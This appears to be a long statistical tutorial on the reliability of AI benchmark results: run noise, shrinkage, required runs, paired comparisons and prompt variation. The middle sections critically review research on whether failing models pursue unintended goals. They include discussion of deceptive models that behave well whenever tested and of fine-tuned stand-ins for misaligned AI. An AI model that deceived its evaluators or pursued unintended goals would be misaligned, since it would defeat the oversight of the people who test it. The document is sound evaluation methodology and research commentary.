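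The correction lowered the standard deviation of the firm constants from 18.9 to 15.5 log points (a log point is roughly 1%). The share of wage variance due to firms fell from about a fifth to 13%. The correlation between the worker and firm constants rose from about 0.06 to 0.28. When noise makes a firm's constant too high, it also makes the constants of that firm's workers too low, and this had hidden the tendency of high-wage workers to work at high-wage firms.

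The estimator needs at least two sources of information about each unit. In Veneto, this requirement reduced the sample from 73,933 firms to 42,489. Kline bounded the effect of the missing firms by assuming first that the wage changes linking them to other firms contained no noise, and then that they were all noise. This put the standard deviation for the larger group of firms between 14.2 and 18.5 log points. Questions with only one completed run cause the same problem in an agent benchmark. They are probably harder than average, since an agent is more likely to run out of time on hard questions, so reporting similar bounds would be better than silently dropping them.

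### Estimates for single questions

The corrected variance shows how much questions differ overall, but not which questions a model persistently fails. For that, the usual method is *shrinkage*, the pull towards the mean that random-effects models apply automatically:

shrunken rate = mean + reliability × (observed rate − mean)

The *reliability* is the true variance divided by the observed variance. In the example, it is 0.025/0.062, or 0.40. A question the model failed in all five runs gets an estimate of 0.3 + 0.40 × 0.7 = 58%, and one it never failed gets 18%.

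Shrinkage makes the individual estimates more accurate on average, but it makes their variance too small. In the example, the shrunken rates have a variance of 0.010, well below the true 0.025. They are suitable for judging a particular question, but the corrected variance is the right measure of how much questions differ.

The formula also treats all questions as one population. If the answer key is wrong for a few questions and every model fails them every time, the formula still pulls their rates towards the overall mean. Rates for questions on a subject where the model is known to do poorly should move towards the average for that subject instead.

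### Retesting the worst questions

The shrunken rate also predicts the model's error rate on new runs of the same questions. Suppose a developer picks out the questions that the model failed in all five runs and tests the same model on them again. The error rate on these questions will fall from 100% to about 58%, although the model hasn't changed. Some of them are hard for the model, but it failed others only by chance and will get some of those right in the new runs. This is *regression to the mean*, and it also raises the error rate on the questions that the model never failed, from 0% to about 18%.

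If the developer had rewritten the prompt between the two tests, the drop from 100% to 58% would look like a large improvement even if the new prompt did nothing. A plot of improvement against the original error rate would be just as misleading, because the worst questions would appear to improve most. To avoid this, the developer can choose the questions using one set of runs with the old prompt and measure their starting error rate using a separate set, also with the old prompt. Alternatively, the developer can retest the chosen questions with both prompts and compare the results.

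The five observed failures are still evidence that these questions, as a group, are harder for the model. Their expected error rate of 58% is nearly twice the model's average, though the model doesn't always fail them.

### How many runs are enough?

A single run has a reliability equal to the intraclass correlation, or ICC. The reliability of an average over n runs is

n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

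This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the correlation we would expect between two separate sets of n runs of the same questions. A common target is 0.8, which requires n = 4 × (1 − ICC)/ICC. With the example's true variance of 0.025 and noise variance of 0.185, that is 4 × 0.185/0.025 = 29.6, or about 30 runs per question.

The table compares the example with two published values. One is the median for the coding models that Zhou and colleagues tested, and the other comes from the agent configurations in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*.

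| Runs | Example (ICC 0.12) | Agent configurations (0.46) | Coding problems (0.74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Needed for 0.8 | 30 | 5 | 2 |

A reliability of 0.8 means that the averages mostly rank the questions correctly, but the error rate for any single question can still be imprecise. After 30 runs, an observed rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

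The number of runs needed is also an estimate, and it can be imprecise in a small study. If the example had only 100 questions, the estimated true variance of 0.025 would have a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of about 0.011. The number of runs needed could then plausibly be from about 14 to more than 200.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (October 2026) applied the formula to an agent's setup instead of to questions. The agent had to find and operate a published scientific model, for example to estimate galaxy distances from images. The experiment varied the information the agent received, how it reasoned, how strongly it was prompted to check its work, its time limit and its language model. This produced 432 configurations for each of four tasks, and each configuration ran five times.

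Across the three tasks where the scientific model was better than the language model alone, differences between configurations accounted for 46.1% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts, meaning finished runs that scored clearly above a trivial answer. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 4.7 such runs per configuration. Among all finished runs, the share was 39.4% and the number of runs needed was 6.2. These figures leave out inconsistency in whether runs finished, because unfinished runs had no score. Over all four tasks, 42% of the configurations finished in some runs and not in others.

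Among genuine attempts, the number of runs needed ranged from 4.1 for one of the genetics tasks to 54 for a set of astronomy questions. The astronomy questions needed so many because nearly all the agents relied on the same weak specialist model, whichever configuration they had, so there was little difference between configurations to detect. The agents weren't especially erratic on these questions. A large number of required runs can mean that the results are noisy or that the units are nearly the same.

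The same ambiguity affects the study by Mustahsan and colleagues (December 2025), who ran agents 64 times per question. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and 50 from FRAMES, which requires combining information from several documents. Intraclass correlations ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. The lowest was for GPT-4o with web search on the hardest GAIA questions, and Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that single-run results are essentially unreliable in that case.

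Yet their figures imply that GPT-4o's results varied less from run to run on the hardest questions than on the easiest ones (a within-question variance of about 0.04, compared with 0.08). GPT-4o got only 6.6% of the hardest questions right, so its success rate could not differ much between them. A single run shows quite reliably that GPT-4o fails nearly all of these questions, but it gives little information about which ones GPT-4o can sometimes answer.

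An improvement in accuracy can be trustworthy even if the intraclass correlation doesn't rise, contrary to what Mustahsan and colleagues argue, because a model can become more accurate on every question while the questions come to differ less. Kline recommends reporting the size of the differences instead of their share of the variance, since the share depends on how noisy the data are. In the example, the report would give a standard deviation of 16 percentage points between questions and add the intraclass correlation.

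They recommend 8 to 16 runs for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because the intraclass correlation in their data fell as they added runs and levelled off at those numbers. They attribute the fall to regression to the mean, but most of it occurs because their formula for the variance between questions doesn't subtract the noise. For GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA questions, the estimate was 0.648 with two runs and 0.561 with 64. Leaving the noise in would by itself produce an estimate of about 0.64 with two runs. For GPT-5 on the same questions, the predicted figure is 0.796 and the reported one is 0.797. The recommended numbers therefore mainly reflect how many runs it takes for the bias to fade. If the noise is subtracted, two runs per question are enough to estimate the variance without this bias, provided there are many questions.

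### Comparing two models

Often the aim is to tell whether one model is better than another, rather than to find a model's persistent errors. Wang distinguishes two sources of uncertainty in a benchmark score. *Prediction noise*, the run noise of the previous sections, comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. *Data noise* comes from the benchmark containing one sample of questions instead of another. It arises from the variance between questions, which has so far counted as signal. That variance helps identify the questions a model keeps failing, but it also makes the model's average score depend on which questions are in the test.

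A *paired comparison* reduces data noise by subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question. The subtraction cancels the question effect in the five-part equation from the previous section, because a hard question is hard for both models. It leaves only the model effects, the model-by-question interactions and the run noise.

In the four-question table from that section, the true error rates have a variance between questions of 0.11 for Model A and 0.03 for Model B. If the two models took tests with different questions, the data noise in the comparison would come from the sum, 0.14. When they are paired on the same questions, it comes from the differences between their true error rates, which have a variance of only 0.08. Run noise adds 0.34 in both cases, so with one run per question, pairing lowers the total only from 0.48 to 0.42. Once many runs have averaged out the run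 noise, pairing removes over 40% of the remaining variance.

Wang finds the same pattern on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison with one run can detect only differences of 11 percentage points or more. Pairing alone or averaging over many runs alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

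In paired comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks, Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. So when two models of similar accuracy get different results on a question, the discrepancy is usually due more to chance in that run than to a lasting difference between the models.

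The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. For most of the benchmarks, Wang also found that with one run per question, the standard error of the difference between two similar models is about the same as that of one model's accuracy. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 70%, that is about 2 percentage points, so the difference has to reach about 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

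Averaging over many runs can make a trivial difference statistically significant. In one of Wang's examples, two models answer each true-or-false question correctly 60% and 61% of the time. Enough runs will establish that the second is better. But taking the majority answer from those runs would bring both models close to 100% accuracy, so the difference may not matter to anyone who can use a majority vote.

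Wang estimates run noise by measuring the noise on each question and averaging, and shows that the more common method, taking the standard deviation of benchmark scores across several runs, wastes most of the data. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the question-level estimate had a variance about 500 times smaller. It works only if chance affects each question independently, so it doesn't apply to random differences in training, which can affect many questions at once.

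### Standard errors for grouped results

Repeated runs can make an average score look far more precise than it is, because rerunning a question adds little information about other questions. Mustahsan and colleagues ran each agent 64 times on each of 50 FRAMES questions, for a total of 3,200 results per agent. Their paper gives a formula for the standard error that treats all 3,200 as independent. For GPT-5, which got 77.3% right, the formula implies a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points. The interval they actually report is 8.5 points either way, which is the right one if the score is meant to apply to questions beyond those 50.

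A *clustered standard error* allows for this by treating each group of related results as one unit. For repeated runs, the analyst averages the runs of each question and calculates the standard error from those averages. The resulting variance of the overall score is 1 + (R − 1) × ICC times what it would be if all results were treated as independent. With five runs and an intraclass correlation of 0.12, this factor is about 1.5. For GPT-5 on FRAMES, it is about 32.

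Questions can also form groups. A reading test might have 100 passages with five questions on each, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of the questions on it wrong. If the correlation between questions on the same passage is 0.3, the variance of the average score is 2.2 times what it would be for 500 unrelated questions. The clustered correction for this also applies to paired comparisons, with the difference between the two models' scores in place of a single model's score. Wang credits the correction to a 2024 paper by Evan Miller but doesn't apply it, so Wang's standard errors may be too small for benchmarks with related questions.

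Data noise doesn't matter if the only questions of interest are the ones in the test. Wang's example is a driving theory test with a published list of questions. A study of whether a model persistently fails certain known questions is similar, so its standard errors need to include only run noise. As with fixed question effects, the conclusions cover only those questions.

### Why more runs can't replace more questions or prompts

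With n questions and R runs of each, the variance of the average score is

variance between questions / n + run noise / (n × R)

Adding runs reduces only the second part. For a fixed total of n × R answers, the second part doesn't change, so it is best to use as many questions as possible. In the earlier example, the variance between questions is 0.025 and the run noise is 0.185. With 500 answers split into 10 questions and 50 runs of each, the standard error of the average error rate is 5.4 percentage points. With 100 questions and five runs of each, it is 2.5, and with 500 questions and one run of each, it is 2.0.

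One run per question is therefore best for measuring the average, but it can't separate persistent errors from noise. Running 250 questions twice each can, and it raises the standard error only to 2.2 points. Estimating each question's error rate reliably takes about 30 runs per question, so the same total number of runs would cover only 16 questions.

*Generalizability theory* extends this reasoning to prompts, models and anything else a researcher might vary. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, and researchers in education have long used it to plan tests. The researcher first decides what the scores should distinguish, such as easy questions from hard ones, and then lists the conditions that would have been equally acceptable, such as other wordings of the prompt. In an initial study, the researcher estimates how much variance comes from each condition and each interaction,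 then uses these estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be.

Suppose that 0.010 of the true variance of 0.025 in the example depends on how the prompt words the questions, so that only 0.015 would persist across wordings. For conclusions about the questions in any reasonable wording, the 0.010 is now a source of error. With 30 runs of a single wording, the reliability is

0.015 / (0.015 + 0.010 + 0.185/30) = 0.48

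Even an unlimited number of runs would raise it only to 0.60, because every run shares the peculiarities of a single wording. Dividing the 30 runs among six wordings gives 0.66, and using 30 wordings once each gives 0.70.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (November 2026) does this calculation for simulated ratings of learners' phrasing, which are meant to distinguish better answers from worse ones. One prompt, one model and one run give a reliability of 0.74. Five runs of the same prompt and model raise it only to 0.78, and no number of runs could raise it above 0.80. Two prompts and two models give 0.88 with only four runs in total. These figures depend on variances the tutorial chose for the simulation, so they don't show how real models behave.

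Reliability also depends on how widely the researcher wants to generalize. With four prompts, three models and one run of each combination, it is 0.93 if the three models represent language models in general. It is 0.98 if the conclusions concern only those three, because their preferences then count as part of what the scores measure.

Adding prompts and models reduces only the errors that differ between them. The tutorial designed all its simulated models to give longer answers higher scores than human graders did. Because every model and prompt had this bias, it counted as real variance between answers and made the scores look more reliable. The tutorial could detect the bias only by comparing the models' scores with human ones, which showed that the gap grew with the length of the answer.

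## Running one model many times on the same question

Scoring answers as right or wrong ignores which wrong answer the model gave. On a question with four options, a model that always picks the same wrong one scores zero, and so does a model that switches between wrong ones and seems to be guessing. The *bias-variance decomposition* distinguishes these cases by splitting a model's error on a question into a consistent part (bias) and a part that changes from run to run (variance). This bias differs from response bias, which is a tendency to favor one kind of answer regardless of the question.

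Statisticians normally use the decomposition to study a training method. They train many models on different samples of data and measure how much the models' predictions differ. Researchers who apply it to language models usually keep the model fixed and vary only the random choice of words and, in some studies, the solved examples that come before the question in the prompt.

### Three ways to be right 40% of the time

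Write each answer as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0s for the rest. If the correct option comes first, the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error of a single answer is its squared distance from that list, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Averaging the lists over many runs gives the average answer, p, which is the share of runs that chose each option. The error then splits in two:

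average error = squared distance from p to the correct answer + average squared distance from single answers to p

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance, which simplifies to 1 − Σp², summed over the options. Suppose a model picks the correct option in 40% of runs and the same wrong option in the other 60%. The squared bias is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, and the variance is 1 − (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.48. The table compares this model with two others that are right equally often.

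| Share of runs choosing each option (correct option first) | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.60 |

If we pick one of the model's wrong answers at random and run the same question again, the variance share is the chance that the new answer is right plus half the chance that it is wrong in a different way. In the last row both chances are 0.4, so the share is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The share on a question can therefore never be lower than the model's accuracy on it.

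All three models have the same accuracy on a single run, but if we took each model's most common answer from many runs, the model in the last row would be right nearly every time and the other two would be wrong nearly every time.

The variance share also differs from the intraclass correlation. If a model fails the same two questions in every run, its intraclass correlation is 1, but its variance share depends on which wrong answers it gives. The share is 0 if the model always gives the same wrong answer to each question, and 1/3 if it picks at random among three wrong options.

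### The "hot mess" study

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied the decomposition to the AI safety question of whether very capable models, when they fail, will consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended or be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They associate bias with pursuing an unintended goal and variance with being a hot mess. Their measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of total error, summed over all questions, that comes from variance. It is 0 if every error is consistent and 1 if none is.

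Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. All of these can write out their reasoning before answering. These models were current in the summer of 2025, when the research took place, and much stronger ones have appeared since. To compare model sizes, the researchers added the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

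The tasks were GPQA (graduate-level science questions), 5,700 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, 500 software problems from SWE-bench, and safety questions on topics such as whether the model would accept being switched off. Hägele and colleagues ran each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of solved examples, with three runs for each set. For the software problems, they recorded which automated tests each solution passed, so two solutions that failed in different ways counted as different answers. They also asked the safety questions without answer options. Those replies had no fixed correct answer to measure bias against, so they converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much the lists varied.

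For multiple-choice questions, the paper's main measure replaces squared distance with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A run's error is −log of the probability it gave the correct option. Suppose there are two options, and the correct one gets 0.9 in one run and 0.1 in another. The errors are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. The central prediction is a geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them, and here it gives each option 50%. Its error, 0.69, is the bias term. The remaining 0.51 is the variance, so error-incoherence is 0.42.

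Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini gave a probability for each option, while the open-weight models chose a single letter. Hägele and colleagues report similar patterns with squared error.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The most robust result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model reasoned at greater length. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how much a model wrote before answering, divided them into groups of equal size, and found this pattern for every model and on every type of task. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions the agent took. On GPQA, the relationship between reasoning length and error-incoherence was nearly the same for Qwen3 models of all sizes, though the larger ones were more accurate.

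Models reason for longer on harder questions, so question difficulty could explain the pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues split each question's runs at the median reasoning length for that question. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with longer reasoning. They found the same pattern on software tasks when they split the runs by number of actions.

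This comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning makes errors less consistent. On a given question, a short argument may lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one could lead to any of them. The difference between the halves would then be a property of the question.

The runs in which the experimenters set the amount of reasoning provide better evidence about cause. A larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So unusually long reasoning is probably more a sign that the model hasn't settled on an answer than a cause of inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanism.

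Averaging several answers had a larger effect than changing the reasoning budget. The experiment used 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, averaged in groups of up to 32. With squared error, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. For the last model in the table above, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.072 and the variance share from 0.60 to 0.13. Error-incoherence therefore depends on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. Averaging is rarely practical for an agent, which may be unable to undo its first attempt before making a second.

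### Are larger models less consistent?

As the Qwen3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Bias fell at about the same rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. Error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions also rose with size for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3.

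In the 2026 LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper's abstract emphasizes the increases. RobertM argues that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments on model size. With Gemma 3, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three main settings showed a clear increase.

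Those two settings are the weakest evidence about language models. One is a survey that Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023 with the original "hot mess" theory that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but the coherence judges disagreed widely, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot.

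In the other setting, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. But these models always chose the most probable next symbol, so they would repeat the same path from the same starting point. All the variance came from using 4,096 different starting points, so it was variation between questions, not between runs.

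### A share of error is not an amount

RobertM also objects to the measure itself. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 1, even though it rarely fails. RobertM asks why anyone should take that number as a sign that the model won't pursue harmful goals. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would be in a much better position, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ from one run to the next. The exception is a model whose training directly rewarded the wrong goal.

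That reply is about the kind of failure and the objection is about the amount, which are easy to confuse when comparing models. Suppose an older model answers 1,000 true-or-false questions, always failing 300 of them and failing another 100 half the time. It makes 350 errors per run on average. Rerunning the questions it got wrong would correct 25 on average, so its error-incoherence is 7%. A newer model always fails 20 questions and fails another 60 half the time. It averages 50 errors per run, of which rerunning would correct 15, so its error-incoherence is 30%. The newer model is more accurate and is inconsistent on fewer questions, but its error-incoherence is about four times as high.

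Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argue that this effect alone could produce the reported increase with size. They show that when each answer is a single letter, the KL version on one question is approximately

(1 − share of runs giving the most common answer) / (1 − share of runs giving the correct answer)

If the most common answer is correct, the two shares are equal and the result is 1, however rarely the model errs. A model that is right eight times out of nine scores as completely incoherent, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores only 0.125. The squared-error version gives these two models 0.89 and 0.11, so changing the formula doesn't remove the problem. For the three models in the table, the KL version gives about 0.67, 0.83 and 1.00.

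Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the same data:

- the entropy of the answers, which is higher when they are spread more evenly over the options
- how often two runs of a question disagree
- how often a run departs from the model's most common answer
- how often the model fails a question that it usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of MMLU and on GPQA, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the three families.

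Both sets of results can be right. Larger models change their answers less often, but when they make an error, a rerun may be more likely to correct it. The alternative measures aren't independent of accuracy either, since a model that is always right never disagrees with itself. To leave accuracy out, one can count how often two wrong answers to the same question match. In the table, the matching rates are 100%, 72% and 33%.

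The finding about reasoning length holds up better against this objection. Models were generally less accurate on the questions where they reasoned longest. Lower accuracy alone would tend to reduce error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose on those questions. When runs on the same question were compared, accuracy hardly differed.

### Does a consistent error show a goal?

Bias measures only whether a model's errors point the same way, which can happen for reasons unrelated to its goals. The small models that imitated an optimizer often stopped short of the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path, not because they had a different goal. RobertM concludes that lack of ability and lack of the right inclination both appear as bias, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about misaligned superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein questions the distinction, arguing that a propensity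 is just a tendency to behave in a certain way and that lack of ability could cause that tendency.

Sohl-Dickstein's definition is fine for describing a disposition, which needn't involve any goal. But the paper's argument about risk depends on whether there is one. A model that wrongly believes a drug is safe and a model that wants to harm patients could recommend the same dose in all 30 runs. They would have the same bias, and telling them apart would require changing the situation, for example by giving each model correct information about the drug. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question also has an error-incoherence of zero, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges.

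RobertM adds that the paper rules out deceptive models by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein disagrees, because a deceptive model would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want, which counts as bias. This is true of errors that someone observes, but a model that behaved well whenever it was tested would produce no such errors to decompose.

In a reply to the post, one of the paper's authors accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The study did not measure how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single transcript are related. The abstract on the ICLR website called the measure "incoherence", and the revised paper calls it "error-incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

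In the reply to RobertM, Sohl-Dickstein defended the inference to future systems, pointing out that regular relationships between model size and prediction error found in small models have often continued to hold in much larger ones. Sohl-Dickstein therefore expects measured trends in bias and variance to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

That is a reasonable argument for taking the measurements, but it works best when there is a steady trend to extrapolate. The trend with model size differs in direction between model families and between easy and hard questions. The trend with reasoning length is steadier, but its cause is unclear, and it comes mostly from tests with a known right answer. It would be risky to conclude from this trend that a future agent with months to pursue a project would lack a consistent goal.

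### When varied answers aren't contradictions

Graham and colleagues identify two cases in which a model can also vary its answers without being confused. The question may be ambiguous, so that different runs interpret it differently, or the model may have no preference between the options but still have to choose one. They cite experiments in which models had to choose between saving the lives of people from different countries. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

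To rule out these explanations, they wrote 175 short, clear questions on which a sensible respondent shouldn't waver, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked 16 commercial models each question 20 times, and another language model grouped the answers into positions, treating answers as different positions only if no one could sincerely hold them together. The models were very consistent, averaging about 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means that all 20 answers were compatible.

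Versions of GPT-4.1 given extra training on narrow sets of bad or slanted examples were much less consistent. One trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions. When asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities in 20 runs, while the original GPT-4.1 always gave the same one. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI and usually report how often they give misaligned answers. That rate could come from one stable character or a mixture of several. Some of the inconsistency may reflect general damage, since the insecure-code model also scored 16 percentage points lower on a mathematics test.

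### Eighty-one answers that stayed wrong

Some errors hardly vary. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, 200 trivia questions, then asked it to answer each one again. The model got 81 wrong the first time, and all 81 were still wrong the second time. In 67 cases it repeated its answer exactly. When asked again in the same conversation, it had corrected only one of the 81 by the third answer, two by the fifth and three by the tenth. It corrected none when asked the original question in a fresh chat.

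When Tran offered the model the option of not answering, it declined on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly twice. Telling it the correct answer fixed 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording. Suggesting a wrong answer also led it to change many correct answers, so the fixes don't imply that the model already contained the correct answers.

The results are weaker evidence of persistence than they seem. The repeated request included the sentence "Do not change your answer unless you are sure you were wrong", which discourages changes, and the earlier answer was still in the conversation and could influence the next one. The fresh chat avoids both problems, but Tran used *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable next word, as at a temperature of zero. A fresh chat therefore largely repeats the original calculation.

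If the models in the table gave one-letter answers by greedy decoding, without reasoning first, the one that chooses a particular wrong option 60% of the time would be wrong in every run, while the one that spreads its errors over three options would always be right. Tran's fresh chats show that the model's preferred answers to these questions were wrong. Measuring how strongly it preferred them would take many fresh chats with random sampling turned on.

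Tran repeated the test on four more sets of questions, using Qwen2.5-7B again and three other open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A fresh chat corrected about 5% of 230 persistent errors in the second Qwen2.5-7B set and almost none in the other three.

### The limits of rerunning one prompt

In all these experiments, bias includes the effects of whatever the researchers didn't vary. Hägele and colleagues varied the solved examples before a question but kept the question's wording and the answer format the same within each set of runs. They also assumed that every answer key was correct, so the effect of a wrong key would count as bias.

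The weights also stayed the same, so a mistake that appears in this trained model but not in others counts as bias, even if retraining with a different random starting point would have removed it. In the statisticians' original decomposition, the same mistake counts as variance.

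## Changing the prompt, the format and the surrounding software

A new prompt wording can raise or lower the error rate of every model (a prompt effect), and it can affect some models more than others (a model-by-prompt interaction). A study with only one prompt can't detect either, because the prompt effect becomes part of the overall mean and the interaction becomes part of the model effect.

### When a wording changes the ranking

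Suppose three models answer the same questions in three wordings, with these long-run error rates.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Model C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A's error rate is 0.2 higher than B's under every wording, so any one of the wordings would give the right comparison between them.

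C has the highest error rate under wording 1 and the lowest under wording 2, with interactions of +0.2 and −0.2 respectively. A researcher who used only wording 1 would conclude that C is more disposed to the error than the other two, while one who used only wording 2 would conclude the opposite, and extra runs with the same wording would make each more confident.

An interaction doesn't always change the ranking. If C's rates were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, it would still respond differently from A and B, but it would be the worst model under every wording.

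When all the models receive the same prompts, the prompt effect cancels out, as the question effect does in a paired comparison, but the interaction remains. With P prompts and R runs of each, and a fixed set of questions, the reliability of the comparison is

V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction)/P + V(noise)/(P × R))

where V(model) is the variance of the lasting differences between models.

### Choosing the wordings

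C's average of 0.4 also depends on which three wordings the researcher chose. If the researcher drew them at random from a wider range, the standard error of that average would be about 0.15, even after unlimited runs of each wording. If the researcher instead kept trying wordings until one produced the error, the average would provide little information about any other wording.

It is better to state the range of variations first and then draw from it at random. The range might be every way customers phrased a request last month, or every combination of four answer formats and five sets of instructions. The results then apply to that range, and readers interested in a different one can see that the results may not apply to it.

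Each wording also needs enough runs. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, analyzed how many brands language models named when they recommended products. Five runs per question were enough to distinguish 250 different questions, with a reliability of 0.96. For five versions of one question about gifts, which Gemini answered, the reliability was only 0.27. Its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.52, so five runs could not establish that the versions differed at all. (Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells such audits, and has withdrawn the reliability figures in the paper's first version because they came from synthetic data.)

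### Five models with five personas

A *persona* is an instruction that tells a model what character to adopt. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) used personas to test whether models have tendencies that persist across prompts. It tested five models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek v3) without a persona and with each of four personas: utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate.

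The 25 combinations then judged one another's kindness. Two of them replied to a question, and a third compared the replies with a list of criteria and chose the kinder one or declared a tie. The judge saw the replies in both orders, and a preference that reversed with the order counted as a tie. From these verdicts, Chang and colleagues estimated T_ij, the chance that judge i would pick combination j's reply as the best of all. The final "trust scores", t, satisfy

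t_j = Σ t_i T_ij, summed over the judges i

so the opinion of a judge counts for more if the other judges rate its own replies highly.

By the law of total variance, differences between the five models' averages made up 21% of the variance in the 25 trust scores, and differences within models made up 79%. Chang and colleagues attribute the 79% to the persona and conclude from the 21% that models have meaningful dispositions that persist across prompts.

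The 21% measures how much these five models' averages differed over these five personas. It is weaker evidence of lasting dispositions than it looks, partly because the other 79% is all the variation within models, which includes the model-by-persona interaction and errors in estimating the scores as well as the persona effect. Randomly dividing the 25 scores into five groups of five would put 4/24 of the variance, or 17%, between groups on average. The reported 21% is well above chance only if most of the 79% is a persona effect common to all the models, since a common effect cancels out when their averages are compared. Chang and colleagues don't report how the 79% divides among these sources.

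The percentages also depend on how extreme the personas are. If the whole 79% came from the persona, making the personas half as far apart would cut that part of the variance to a quarter and raise the models' share from 21% to 52%. Making them twice as far apart would lower the models' share to 6%. The personas in this test were all mild and positive, although the prompt for the empathetic one asked for "warm, supportive, and understanding" behavior, which is close to the trait the judges were scoring. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues gave one model the personas of 20 historical figures, including Martin Luther King and Lenin. Using those personas in the test of five models would probably have lowered the models' share below 21%.

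In a simpler comparison from the same study, the models had no persona and only the source of the questions changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of five for kindness on questions from Reddit, on moral dilemmas about AI, and on requests that volunteers had written to a chatbot. Grok 4 ranked fourth on the Reddit questions but second on the volunteers' requests.

### The same models in different software

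A *scaffold* is software that organizes a model's work, for example by giving it tools or dividing a task into several calls to the model. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models that were current in February 2026 on four safety benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds:

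- *ReAct*, in which the model could reason and use simple tools before answering
- a critic, in which a second copy of the model reviewed the answer and the first could then revise it
- *map-reduce*, in which the model split the question into parts, answered each part separately and then combined the answers

Gringras planned for every model to answer the same 2,617 questions in all four configurations, and analyzed 60,112 answers after exclusions. On average, ReAct and the critic each lowered the rate of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3.

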